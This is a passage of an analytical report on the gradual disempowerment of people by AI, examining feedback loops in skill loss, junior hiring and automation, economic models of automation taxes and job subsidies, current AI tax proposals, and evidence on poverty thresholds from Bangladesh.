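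The links between domains matter more than the starting point. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people lose one unit of influence over the economy, and that 70% of a loss in any domain persists into the next year. On its own, the loss would fade. If the economy and the state also each pass 20% of their loss on to the other every year, the total loss still shrinks by 10% a year. If they pass on 40%, it grows by 10% a year. Neither domain would have tipped alone, so a government that measured each one separately would find nothing alarming.

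### Loops that push back

When automation displaces workers, they can move to tasks that didn't exist before. This balancing loop has been strong in the past. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to weaken because earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, while AI may also be better at the new tasks. The loop's gain is the share of new tasks in which people still outcompete AI at the going wage.

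Falling wages also slow the replacement of workers, since cheaper workers make it less attractive. This effect ends when running an AI system costs less than the lowest wage that people can live on or that the law allows. It can also be slow to start. In a simplified simulation that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable, and collapse shortly before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that workers are safe.

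Voters can also react against AI. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that in the gradual scenarios all feedback makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise against AI or resist it for psychological reasons, and countries to take different paths. The reaction may come early, because people respond to what they expect to happen. He compares this to a bank run, which can destroy a sound bank.

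Opposition changes the sign of one link in the calculation above. Suppose each unit of lost economic influence makes voters more active, which adds 0.4 units to their political influence, and they use that to win back economic influence at the same rate. The economic loss then disappears within about three years. So the dispute is mainly about whether people who lose economic power gain or lose political power as a result.

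Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether states and cultures could act as checks. They argue that a check can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supports people who no longer earn wages, it gains economic leverage over them while needing their taxes less. Jedlička is right that they give little attention to organised resistance. But neither side estimates how strong any of these loops is, so we can't tell from their arguments which would dominate.

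### A threshold for losing skills

Skill is the part of the argument for which researchers have claimed a formal threshold. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model people who hand tasks to AI and lose the ability to do them. With the paper's standard rates, the equations are

dH/dt = 0.05·(H + 0.01)·(1 − H)·(1 − D) − 0.03·H·D

dD/dt = 0.5·(K − H + D)·D·(1 − D)

H is human skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks people delegate to AI. K is AI's capability, where 1 means equal to a human expert. In the first equation, people learn only from tasks they still do themselves, learn faster if they already have some skill, and forget in proportion to how much they delegate. In the second, people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate.

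When K is below 1, the model has two stable states, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and full delegation. The skilled state becomes unstable at K = 1, so 1 is the critical value in the strict sense. The unskilled state is stable at every K, even when the AI can do almost nothing, because people in the model keep delegating if everyone else does.

The published threshold of about K = 0.85 comes from simulations of 100 people over 200 steps. They start with a skill of 0.8 and delegate 10% of tasks. The simulations include random noise, and AI fails in 5% of steps. Park and colleagues also assume that AI covers 70% of tasks, although this "scope" appears in neither equation. Average skill stays above 0.8 when K is below 0.80, but falls to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. Park and colleagues named the effect after a paradox in ecology, in which a richer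 food supply can destabilise populations of predators and prey.

They attribute the gap between 0.85 and 1 to noise, which can push people over the boundary between the two stable states. The starting point matters at least as much. The table illustrates roughly where the equations tip without noise, AI failures or the limit on scope.

| Starting skill | Tasks already delegated | Skill collapses if K is above |
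|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10% | about 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 10% | about 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 2% | about 0.96 |

The same AI can thus be harmless to a group of experts who seldom use it and ruinous to a less skilled group that already relies on it. Park and colleagues tested the threshold by varying the learning, forgetting and adoption rates and the scope, and it stayed between about 0.82 and 0.93. They didn't vary the starting skill in these checks, so 0.85 is better read as the boundary for one assumed population than as a property of AI.

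Park and colleagues placed real AI systems on this scale by dividing the systems' scores on four professional tests by human experts' scores. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. If the scale were right, AI would have crossed the threshold more than three years ago. The researchers warn that tests can overstate competence in real work, and they call the threshold a hypothesis that long-term studies have yet to test.

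They also recommend doing 20% of tasks without AI, which they say preserves 92% more skill. At K = 0.9, simulated skill is indeed 92% higher with the rule, at 0.305 instead of 0.159. But the group started at about 0.8, so it still loses more than 60% of its skill, which contradicts the introduction's claim that the rule preserves the majority of human capability. Only the strictest rule they tested, 40% of tasks without AI, lifts skill above 0.5, the level they treat as resilient.

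The claim that the loss is practically irreversible is weaker still. According to the paper, a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. But under the first equation, if people who had lost all skill stopped delegating completely, their skill would return to 0.5 in about 90 steps, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Full delegation takes about 70 steps to lower skill from 0.8 to 0.1, so recovery takes roughly as long as the loss. The paper's supplement gives a recovery time of about 2,000 steps, while its main text gives about 78. People stay trapped in this model because they keep delegating while AI is available and others use it. That is good news for policy, since a rule or a price can change how much people delegate.

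Calculators are safe in this account because they cover a tiny share of mental work. People might also use the time AI frees to build other skills. In a version of the model with two skills, this helps while AI is good at only one of them but stops helping once AI is good at both.

### What tests of lost skill have found

The best-known measurement comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. Within about three months, the share of examinations in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could explain part of the drop, as could tiredness among the doctors, because the clinics also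 became busier.

Park and colleagues turned the 21% into a forgetting rate of 0.02 a week. At that rate, detection would halve after about 35 weeks, a prediction someone could check. One before-and-after comparison can't show whether the loss continues, levels off or reverses when the AI is gone. It also can't show whether there is a threshold, because all the doctors used much the same technology.

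*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) found that students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than a control group on an exam taken without it. This is evidence that they learned less, not that they lost a skill they already had, though the feedback model treats the two alike. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no such harm. How people use AI may therefore matter more than how capable it is, and hints can be easier to adopt than days without AI.

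The other evidence is weaker. In one study, about 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after long use of autopilots. Park and colleagues treat this as a 38% fall in average skill, though the pilots' manual skills held up well. Park and colleagues also fit the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The fit is good, but the pandemic, curriculum changes and other trends also affected the scores, and the researchers acknowledge that the data can't establish a cause.

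Together, the studies indicate that people probably lose or fail to build some skills when a tool does the work. They don't yet show that people then delegate more because they are less skilled, which would complete the loop.

### Fewer juniors, then fewer experts

A profession can lose its skills if too few juniors are trained to replace the members who retire. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) call this the "Missing Junior Loop" in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Junior lawyers learn by reviewing routine contracts, and junior programmers by fixing minor faults. AI can do much of this work cheaply, so firms hire fewer juniors, and years later there are fewer experts to notice when AI makes a mistake.

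In their equation, existing expertise decays at a constant rate, and new expertise forms in proportion to (theory)^γ × (practice)^(1 − γ), where γ measures how much of a job one can learn from books. If practice falls by 90%, expertise eventually settles at 20% of its old level when γ is 0.3, and at 50% when γ is 0.7. If realistic simulators made up for half of the lost practice in the first case, expertise would settle at about 66%.

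This equation has no tipping point. Expertise falls smoothly as practice falls and recovers when practice returns, because the inflow doesn't depend on how many experts there are. But Catalini and colleagues write that juniors learn by watching experts work out which details matter. If juniors depend heavily on this, a shortage of experts slows the training of new ones, and a second resting state becomes possible, as it does when learning requires existing skill. Whether a profession could tip depends on how well its juniors can learn without seniors, which probably differs a lot between surgery and accounting.

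The paper also describes a "Codifier's Curse", which affects experts already at work. Each time an expert corrects an AI system, the correction can become training data that makes the expert less necessary. The gain of this reinforcing loop is the share of corrections that companies record and use. An individual expert can't stop it by refusing to make corrections, because someone else with similar knowledge will take the fee.

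The paper gives less weight to a balancing loop. If experts become scarce, their pay rises, and training juniors becomes worthwhile again. But training takes years, and a firm that pays for it may lose the trainee to a rival. Firms will probably train too few people, too late, unless employers share the cost or a government subsidises it.

### Would the owners stay in charge?

People could lose their wages without losing their influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of the disempowerment argument unconvincing because people will still own capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to their human owners, and AI can invest that income at least as well as it invests anyone else's. The economist Tyler Cowen also assumes that people will own AI systems and therefore control them. Owners who understand what their systems are doing could stop them, and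 politicians who see bad results could change the rules.

The blogger thezvi argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people will lose control of AI systems they still own. Supervision takes time, so owners who insist on understanding each decision earn less than owners who let the system run. Over the years, wealth moves to those who delegate, even if every AI system does what its owner wants.

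The strength of this reply depends on how much supervision costs. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, reinvest everything, and differ only in whether they supervise their AI. If supervision lowers the yearly return from 10% to 8%, the supervising group still owns about 41% of the total after 20 years. If it lowers the return from 30% to 10%, that group owns about 3%. Better tools for checking AI would narrow the gap, and a rule requiring everyone to supervise would close it, at least within one country.

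Knowing about a problem also isn't always enough to fix it. The head of a company may see that a practice harms people and still continue it, because stopping would only hand the business to a competitor. Capital has not always protected its owners through fast technological change either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay in which Beren Millidge notes that England's landed aristocracy was rich when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

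The objection is still a good one against the claim that everyone loses. In many versions of the story, some people become enormously rich and powerful, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself notes that only a small fraction of people own much capital. For someone with no savings, it makes little difference whether AI systems or a few shareholders hold the power. The reply also doesn't fully explain how the last owners would lose control, since they would have strong reasons to guard against it. It is therefore easier to explain how power could become concentrated among a few people than how everyone could be disempowered.

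### Which loops show up in the data

The clearest sign so far is in the hiring of young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson and co-authors, 2025) reported a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. Catalini and colleagues cite it as evidence of falling demand for beginners.

This decline fits the first step of the Missing Junior Loop. It could have other causes, such as higher interest rates or the end of the technology hiring boom after the pandemic, but to explain the decline, these would have to affect beginners in exposed jobs more than other workers. The later steps, in which having fewer experts leads to more automation, would take years to appear. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, so there was no sign in the data that AI was displacing workers of all ages.

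| Loop | What people have observed | What they have not |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer junior posts | Lower employment of young workers in exposed jobs | A shortage of experts that leads firms to automate more |
| Loss of skill through disuse | Worse results without AI after a period of using it | A threshold, or more delegation because of lost skill |
| Competitive pressure | Firms adopting AI to save time and money | Firms failing because they kept people in charge |
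| Lobbying | AI companies opposing some regulation | Profits from favourable rules paying for enough lobbying to win more |
| Cultural change | A chatbot persona passing into later models | People losing their say over which ideas spread |

The last three loops are still conjecture, because the observations in the middle column would be the same without a loop. Firms buy useful tools whether or not their rivals do, and every industry lobbies.

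Labour's share of income should fall if AI is replacing workers on a large scale. Kulveit and colleagues cite a stable share of 60%, but that is one of several measures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for businesses outside farming fell from about 63% around 2000 to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of that fall happened before 2015, long before companies could use AI chatbots, so the low level is weak evidence about AI. A further fall would be stronger evidence if it were concentrated in the industries that use AI most.

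## Could a tax on automation or a subsidy for jobs tip firms back towards workers?

Economists have begun to model the competitive pressure on firms to replace workers, and four papers from 2026 differ on what a tax could do. In one, a small, temporary tax or subsidy can move a local economy from widespread automation back to widespread employment. In another, automation is always profitable, and a tax only reduces how much firms automate. All four are preprints, circulated before peer review, and most of their numbers are illustrative.

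### One firm's payroll is another firm's revenue

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, model a local economy of service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that all rent the same AI and pay by use. Each firm either augments, giving the AI to its full team, or automates, using the AI to replace a share d of the team. Augmented firms earn more from each dollar of local demand, because people can adapt the work to the customer, check it and take responsibility for it, while automated firms save on wages.

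The firms depend on one another because employees spend part of their pay locally. A firm that keeps its team pays all the wages, but other firms receive most of the spending. If enough firms automate, the market becomes too small to support the teams that remain. The title refers to the "big push", an older theory of industrialisation. In that theory, factories create customers for each other through the wages they pay, so investment succeeds if many firms invest at once.

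With wages fixed, the model comes down to two equations:

M(x) = K·[q − μ·d·(1 − x)]

G(x) = κ·M(x) − d·K

Here x is the share of firms that keep their full teams, K is the yearly payroll of a full team, and M(x) is the demand each firm faces. Demand when every firm keeps its team is q times payroll, μ is the share of payroll that returns as local demand, and κ is the extra margin an augmented firm earns on each dollar of demand. Banerjee and Wang call G(x) the gain from augmentation. Unlike the gain of a loop, it is a sum of money, and a firm keeps its team if G(x) is positive.

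Setting G to zero gives two cutoffs for d, one for when all other firms automate and one for when none do:

d1 = κq/(1 + κμ)

d2 = κq

In the central case, q is 2.61, μ is 0.61 and κ is 0.15, which puts the cutoffs at 0.359 and 0.392. If AI can replace less than 35.9% of a team, keeping the team is more profitable than automating, even when every other firm automates. If it can replace more than 39.2%, automating is more profitable even when no other firm does it. The coordination region lies between the cutoffs, where either widespread automation or widespread retention of workers can sustain itself.

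The value of q comes from the 2022 US Economic Census, in which professional, scientific and technical firms took in $2.667 trillion and paid $1.023 trillion in wages. Banerjee and Wang derive μ from estimates of how many local jobs each new job supports. They choose κ using economy-wide markups as a rough guide and say it is not an estimate.

One of their scenarios has AI replacing 37.5% of a team. For a firm with a payroll of $1 million, the yearly figures are:

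| | All other firms keep their teams | All other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| Demand the firm faces | $2,610,000 | $2,381,000 |
| Extra margin from keeping the team | $391,500 | $357,200 |
| Wages saved by automating | $375,000 | $375,000 |
| Gain from keeping the team | +$16,500 | −$17,800 |

In this model, a firm does best by doing what the others do. Each additional 1% of firms that automate reduces the gain from keeping a team by about $343 a year, which is the strength of the competitive pressure. The gain is zero at the critical mass, when 51.9% of firms keep their teams. Above that level, firms that reconsider rebuild their teams, and below it they automate.

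Every firm can end up worse off if they all automate. Suppose automated firms earn a margin of 30 cents per dollar of demand and augmented firms earn 45 cents (the 15-cent difference is κ, but the two margins are invented). Each firm then makes about $175,000 a year if all keep their teams and $89,000 if all automate.

### How large a push?

If every firm has automated, the first to rebuild its team would lose $17,800. A wedge, meaning a tax or subsidy that changes the relative profit of two choices, would have to cover that loss, which is 1.8% of the team's payroll, or about 4.8% of the wages of the people the firm would rehire. These percentages follow from Banerjee and Wang's formula but do not appear in their paper.

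A wedge of half that size achieves nothing, because the first firm to rebuild would still lose money. With a wedge slightly above 1.8%, every firm that gets the chance to reorganise rebuilds its team, and each one that does makes rebuilding easier for the next. If firms look only at current profit, the government can end the wedge once more than 51.9% of them have full teams, and the rest will still rebuild.

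The recovered economy is fairly robust. To push it back into automation, a government would have to penalise full teams by more than 1.65% of payroll. Between a penalty of 1.65% and a subsidy of 1.8%, the economy stays in whichever state it is already in, which is hysteresis, as in the town of cyclists.

A tax on automated firms gives the same incentive as a subsidy for augmented ones, but the two affect the government's budget very differently. A subsidy of 1.8% of payroll for every professional services firm in the United States would cost about $18 billion a year by the end of the recovery. A tax raises money at first but nothing once firms have rebuilt their teams, so a government can't rely on it to pay for anything lasting.

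The 1.8% leaves out the cost of rebuilding a team. If recruiting and training cost half a year's pay per person, and the firm discounts the future at 5% a year, the wedge has to be about 2.7% of payroll.

### Firms that look ahead

A firm can't reorganise every week, so it has to guess what the market will be like until it can next do so. Suppose 60% of firms have full teams when the subsidy ends, and keeping a team is still profitable at that moment. If managers expect other firms to automate at their next chance, they also expect demand to shrink before they can respond. They therefore automate now, which makes the expectation come true.

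Banerjee and Wang work out the share of full teams above which such a pessimistic cascade cannot happen. If switching costs nothing, it is

x*·[1 + ρ/(r + ρ)]

where x* is the critical mass of 51.9%, r is the discount rate, and ρ is how often a firm gets to reorganise, in times per year. The table applies this formula to the central case with a discount rate of 5%, starting from full automation.

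| Average time between reorganisations | Years of support if firms look only at current profit | Share of full teams needed if they look ahead | Years of support if they look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7 | 87% | 20 |
| 5 years | 4 | 93% | 14 |
| 2 years | 1.5 | 99% | 9 |
| 1 year | 0.7 | out of reach | no fixed end |

In the last row, a cascade could start even if every firm had a full team. Flexible firms recover fastest, but they also have reason to fear that every other firm will reverse quickly.

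If managers expect a recovery, it can begin without any subsidy when only 8% of firms have full teams, given two years between reorganisations. A credible promise of support could therefore partly replace the support itself. Severance costs also help by lowering the safe share, which falls from 99% to 85% in the two-year case if automating costs a firm 5% of a year's payroll.

Banerjee and Wang also consider an economy with random shocks to profitability, large enough that each choice is sometimes clearly better. If firms can reorganise almost continuously, history stops mattering, and the economy settles on whichever choice pays when exactly half of the other firms make it. At 37.5% displacement that choice is narrowly automation, because the critical mass is just above one half. A temporary wedge would have no lasting effect there, but according to the same formula a permanent one of 0.07%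 of payroll would be enough to tip firms back towards workers.

### A narrow target

These results hold only for a narrow range of parameter values. The table shows what happens when κ changes by one cent per dollar in either direction and everything else stays the same, including displacement at 37.5%.

| κ | Coordination region | Outcome without a wedge | Wedge to restart from full automation | Wedge to keep full teams afterwards |
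|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 33.7% to 36.5% | Automation only | 4.2% of payroll | 1.0%, permanently |
| 0.15 | 35.9% to 39.2% | Either | 1.8% | None |
| 0.16 | 38.0% to 41.8% | Full teams only | None | None |

Both outcomes are possible only if κ is between about 0.144 and 0.157. Nobody has measured κ for firms that use AI, and Banerjee and Wang's scenarios range from 0.08 to 0.20. The ratio of demand to payroll also matters. If κ were 0.15, accounting firms, whose revenue is 2.43 times their payroll, would automate regardless of what other firms did. Advertising firms, whose revenue is 3.15 times their payroll, would keep their teams.

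Wages also fall as employment drops. Lower wages make teams cheaper but also reduce spending, and in Banerjee and Wang's calculations the net effect narrows the coordination region, where both outcomes are possible. If wages fall by 0.15% for each 1% drop in employment, the region's lower edge rises from 35.9% to 37.9% displacement, so only full teams remain possible at 37.5%. If wages fall by 0.10% instead, both outcomes remain possible at 37.5%, but the wedge needed to start a recovery falls from 1.8% to about 0.3% of payroll.

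New jobs for displaced workers have a similar effect. If these jobs quickly replaced more than about 52% of the workers' lost earnings locally, demand would hold up well enough for firms to rebuild their teams unaided. Transfers that replaced the same earnings would act on the same term in the model. The feedback loop also weakens if firms' owners spend much of their profit locally, but in the central case they don't.

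Differences between firms are probably the main reason a tipping point might not exist. Banerjee and Wang give each firm its own additional cost of keeping a team and show that this variation smooths the threshold. The feedback is weak, changing the gain from keeping a team by only 3.4% of payroll between the two extremes. If the additional costs follow a bell curve, a tipping point can therefore exist only when their standard deviation is below about 1.4% of payroll, and real firms surely differ by more than that.

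If the standard deviation is instead 5% and the average cost is zero, about 49% of firms keep full teams without a wedge and 68% with a wedge of 1.8% of payroll. The policy would be useful, and the loop would add to its effect, but the government would have to keep it going because the share returns to 49% when the wedge ends. As in Granovetter's crowd model, the spread of costs matters more than the average.

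Above a displacement of 39.2%, the wedge must be permanent even if all firms are identical. At 42%, firms need a wedge of 6.7% of payroll to return from full automation, and about 2.9% a year to keep full teams afterwards. If AI improves and κ stays the same, the permanent wedge rises by one percentage point of payroll for each additional point of displacement, reaching about 21% at a displacement of 60%.

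Such a tax or subsidy is worthwhile only while the economy is better off with full teams. In the example with margins of 30 and 45 cents, that holds up to a displacement of about 48%, if buyers value both kinds of service equally. Banerjee and Wang do not argue for preserving every job. They also treat payments to a distant AI supplier as a loss to the local economy, so the answer might differ for a country that is home to the supplier.

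Their argument also covers only services in which people bring in extra revenue as the market grows. In other lines of work, AI may bring in more revenue than people do from additional customers, and firms automate because it helps them expand. The lost wages can still shrink the market for other firms, so automation that makes sense in one industry can tip another towards automating too.

### When automation always pays

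*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) also starts from the observation that workers are customers, but its model has no tipping point. N firms sell the same product, and each decides what share of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the firm s, but each further task is harder to automate. Every layoff also reduces total demand by ℓ. Since the firms share the market equally, the firm that lays off the worker loses only ℓ/N of this.

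Each firm therefore automates up to the point

(s − ℓ/N)/k

where k measures how quickly the difficulty grows. If the firms chose jointly to maximise their total profit, they would stop at (s − ℓ)/k. A tax of ℓ·(1 − 1/N) per automated task closes the gap, because it charges each firm for the demand it takes from the others.

In one set of the paper's illustrative values, AI does a task for 30% of the wage, workers spend half of their income on the industry's product, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of lost wages. With seven firms and k equal to one wage, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although 35% would be best for all of them. The corrective tax is 30% of the worker's wage. At half that rate, firms automate 50%, and if the government abolishes the tax, they return to 65%.

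Outside the coordination region, automation falls in proportion to the tax, as smoking does when tobacco tax rises. Even a tax that is too low is worth having there. The loss grows with the square of the excess automation, so half the ideal tax removes half the excess and three quarters of the loss. In the coordination region, by contrast, half the necessary tax or subsidy has no effect if every firm has automated.

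A tax on profits doesn't change a firm's best choice, because it takes the same percentage whether or not the firm automates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find in *The AI Layoff Trap* that a basic income doesn't change it either. An industry pact might succeed in Banerjee and Wang's model, where firms need only trust that the others will keep their teams. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, however, each firm gains by breaking the pact even if all the others honour it.

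κ accounts for the difference between the two models. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume at first that a task yields the same output whether a person or an AI does it, so a firm with a full team gains nothing extra from a larger market. If κ is zero in Banerjee and Wang's formulas, both cutoffs are zero and automation always wins. Finding out which model fits an industry would require measuring whether firms that keep their staff earn more per dollar of demand than comparable firms that don't.

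The size of the tax in the example depends heavily on the assumption that workers spend half their income on their own industry's product. This is plausible only if the "industry" is a large part of the economy. If they spend 5%, the tax falls to 3% of the wage, and firms automate 69.5% of tasks instead of the ideal 66.5%. Most of the lost spending then hurts other industries, and the paper's benchmark leaves those industries out.

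Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the tax revenue on retraining. If retraining raised the share of lost wages that workers recover from 30% to 65%, the required tax would halve. They also report that falling wages and new competitors do not remove the problem, and that more productive AI makes it worse, because each firm then also automates to take market share from the others.

### Losing jobs faster than new ones appear

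Both of these models depend on how much work AI can do, while *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) focuses on how fast AI improves. Chen presents it as a stress test of the US economy, not a forecast. In its model, layoffs reduce wages and therefore spending, firms sell less than they expected, and the squeeze on their margins drives them to automate more. The creation of new tasks for people works against this.

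Chen distinguishes three regimes. If new tasks appear faster than AI takes over old ones, labour's share of income holds steady or rises. If AI takes over tasks somewhat faster than new ones appear, the share falls and then settles at a lower level. If AI capability grows faster than a critical rate, the reinforcing loop dominates and the share keeps falling towards zero unless the government intervenes.

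The published formula for the critical rate deserves little trust. With Chen's parameter values, it gives about 44% a year, and including new tasks would only raise that figure. Yet in the simulations without a policy response, labour's share collapses towards zero at 20% a year. The proof also states a stability condition that is the opposite of what the accompanying expression implies. Finally, a labour share near zero is hard to reconcile with the paper's assumption that firms end up automating only about half of all tasks.

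Chen ran 2,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters, including the rate at which new tasks appear. In the median run, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers. About 14% of the runs produced a demand shortfall of more than 30%. Those figures depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters, so they are better evidence of which parameters matter than of how likely a crisis is. The speed of AI progress and the creation of new tasks mattered most in Chen's sensitivity tests.

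Direct replacement in this model depends on what AI costs compared with wages, so a tax on AI would slow replacement and give new tasks more time to appear. How long the tax lasts therefore matters as much as its rate. Timing also matters for the simulated policy, a transfer to workers, which works much better if it starts early.

### Firms stuck with poor work design

Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, describes a trap inside a single firm. It involves two stocks, the skills that let workers benefit from AI and the quality of workplace design, such as whether employees can overrule the AI and learn from working with it. Better design helps skills grow, and skilled workers make good design more profitable. A firm with few skills finds it cheapest to make its staff subordinate to the software, so they lose skills faster than they gain them and the firm stays low-skilled.

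According to Espinal Maya's propositions, such a firm can settle in a low state, the "automation trap", or a high one, separated by an unstable threshold. Large spending on education, a subsidy for better work design, or a legal minimum standard could move it from the low state to the high one. Work design and workers' skills strengthen each other, so the paper recommends combining them. A subsidy for redesign does much less in a firm whose workers lack the skills to use the new design.

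Temporary support is more promising here than in the model with local demand, because skills last for a while after the support ends. But the propositions show only that a threshold exists, not where it is. They also imply that firms with mostly routine work are right to choose the automated design, so a universal subsidy would waste money on them.

Espinal Maya's data come from a survey of 6,799 Colombian manufacturers in 2019 and 2020, in which better-managed firms innovated more. This fits the theory, but the same pattern would appear if firms improved smoothly with no trap. A better test is the paper's prediction that firms cluster in two groups, with few in the middle. If measurements of many firms showed one cluster instead, the claim that a trap exists would be hard to defend.

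### Tax systems already contain a wedge

Governments already change the relative cost of people and machines, usually in favour of machines. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) notes that tax rates on labour are generally much higher than those on capital, which gives companies a reason to replace employees with AI. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argued in 2020 that the American tax system favours automation in this way. According to the survey *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the debate on robot taxes began with this concern and with the question of how to replace lost revenue from taxes on wages. The survey also cites sceptics who think that such taxes are hard to define, administer and justify.

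The existing gap can be larger than the wedges in Banerjee and Wang's model, which has no taxes. American employers pay social contributions of 7.65% on most wages. If these are added to the model's payroll, a firm that replaces 37.5% of its team saves 40.4% of that payroll. This exceeds the upper cutoff of 39.2%, so automation becomes the only outcome.

Exempting the jobs at risk from these contributions would bring the economy back into the coordination region. Firms that still had full teams would then keep them. Firms that had already automated would need a further 1.8% of payroll to return, so taxing people and software equally would do more to prevent automation than to reverse it. The effect would be smaller if employers pass their contributions on to workers through lower wages, as they partly do over time.

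### The taxes on offer in late 2026

Politicians and researchers have proposed many taxes on AI, but few are aimed at a firm's choice between replacing workers and keeping them. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and automation, along with general tax reforms. The automation taxes, which employers would pay, include a robot tax and equal tax treatment of labour and capital. Most of the other options have different aims, such as raising revenue or making data centres pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours.

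Data centres attract the most attention in the US Congress. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) describes Senator Ron Wyden's draft excise tax on their gross revenue, with the rate still undecided, and Senator Ruben Gallego's proposal for a 10% rate. Several bills would also stop data centres from deducting the full cost of their equipment immediately. According to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), Senator Mark Warner's narrower version of that change would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years.

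These taxes would raise the price of AI, which has little effect on employment as long as AI is cheap. Suppose an automated firm spends $50,000 a year on AI to replace $375,000 of wages, and an augmented firm, which also uses AI, spends $20,000. A 10% tax that AI companies passed on in full would cost the automated firm only $3,000 more than the augmented one, a sixth of the $17,800 needed to start a recovery in Banerjee and Wang's central case. Reaching $17,800 would take a tax of about 59%. A tax on the wages saved could reach it at a rate of about 4.8%.

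Other proposals would tax tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models read and write and by which providers usually charge. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reported in June that some progressives favoured a token tax, while others wanted to tax data centres' energy use. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* rates a token tax as easy to audit and an automation levy as hard to audit, because someone has to establish which jobs a machine has replaced.

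*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) responds that providers can redefine what counts as a token, and cites an estimate that the price per token has fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year. At that pace, a fixed charge equal to 10% of today's price would be 20 times the price a year later. The paper finds more merit in a levy of around 3% on AI revenue, which would rise and fall with prices. In the example above, though, the levy differs by only $900 a year between the two firms, so it may be a sensible source of revenue but would hardly affect hiring.

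*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that a tax on capital reduces inequality less in the short run if the revenue subsidises labour than if everyone receives an equal payment. A government may therefore have to choose between a subsidy, which is better at keeping people in work, and equal payments, which are better at narrowing income gaps.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, conclude that governments should start taxing AI when cognitive workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs. A tax becomes worthwhile at that threshold, but the economy doesn't tip there. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reported in September on a US bill that would use a token tax to pay for work in housing, infrastructure and care if AI causes mass unemployment.

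In a model with hysteresis, waiting for mass unemployment before acting is expensive. With κ at 0.14, a permanent wedge of 1.0% of payroll is enough to keep full teams in place, but bringing them back after every firm has automated takes 4.2%. If employment responded smoothly to taxes and subsidies, waiting would be reasonable, since the same rate would have the same effect later.

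## Could transfers or shared ownership of capital stop people's economic share from shrinking?

A tax on automation changes what firms find profitable. A government could instead give people money or a stake in firms' capital. A regular payment is a parameter, like a tax rate. A one-off gift is a single change to a stock, in this case the household's wealth, like removing fish from a turbid lake. Its effect lasts only if it moves the household past a threshold. The best-known evidence for such a threshold comes from rural Bangladesh.

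### A cow and a cart

In *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (2022), Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues followed about 6,000 extremely poor households for 11 years. In 2007 the development organisation BRAC gave households in 20 randomly chosen areas productive assets worth about 9,045 taka, or $490 after adjusting for local prices. Nine in ten chose a cow. The households also received training and, for 40 weeks, help with living costs. Households in 20 other areas waited several years for the programme.

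The women in these households mostly worked as casual farm labourers or domestic servants, while richer women in the same villages kept livestock. Wealth was similarly divided. Most households owned productive assets worth either a few hundred taka or several hundred thousand, and few were in between. The gift moved more than 3,000 households into that gap, which let Balboni and colleagues observe whether their assets then grew or shrank.

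They estimated a threshold of 9,309 taka ($504), slightly more than the price of a cow. The gift lifted about 66% of the households above that threshold. Over the next four years those households increased their assets by 16% on average, while those still below it lost 14%. The gap between the two groups was still widening after 11 years.

Most of the households below the threshold had owned nothing before the gift and fell short by only about 300 taka, roughly the price of a cart or a cowshed. Balboni and colleagues think the lack of a cart or shed is the most likely explanation for the threshold. A cow earns more if its owner can take the milk to a distant market, but nobody in these villages rents out a cart for one day a week, and the poor can't borrow to buy one. Without a cart or shed, the cow earns too little to pay for its feed, or the family sells it.

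If this account is right, giving half as much to twice as many people would waste the money. Three quarters of the recipients owned assets worth less than 1,000 taka, so a gift half the size would have left them with about 5,500 taka at most.

### Doubts about the threshold

BRAC randomised its gift, but households' starting assets were not random, and a family with a cart may differ from one without in other ways. Balboni and colleagues found that households with similar starting assets in the comparison villages did not split into two groups. The pattern also held when they compared households that had started with the same assets but faced different estimated thresholds.

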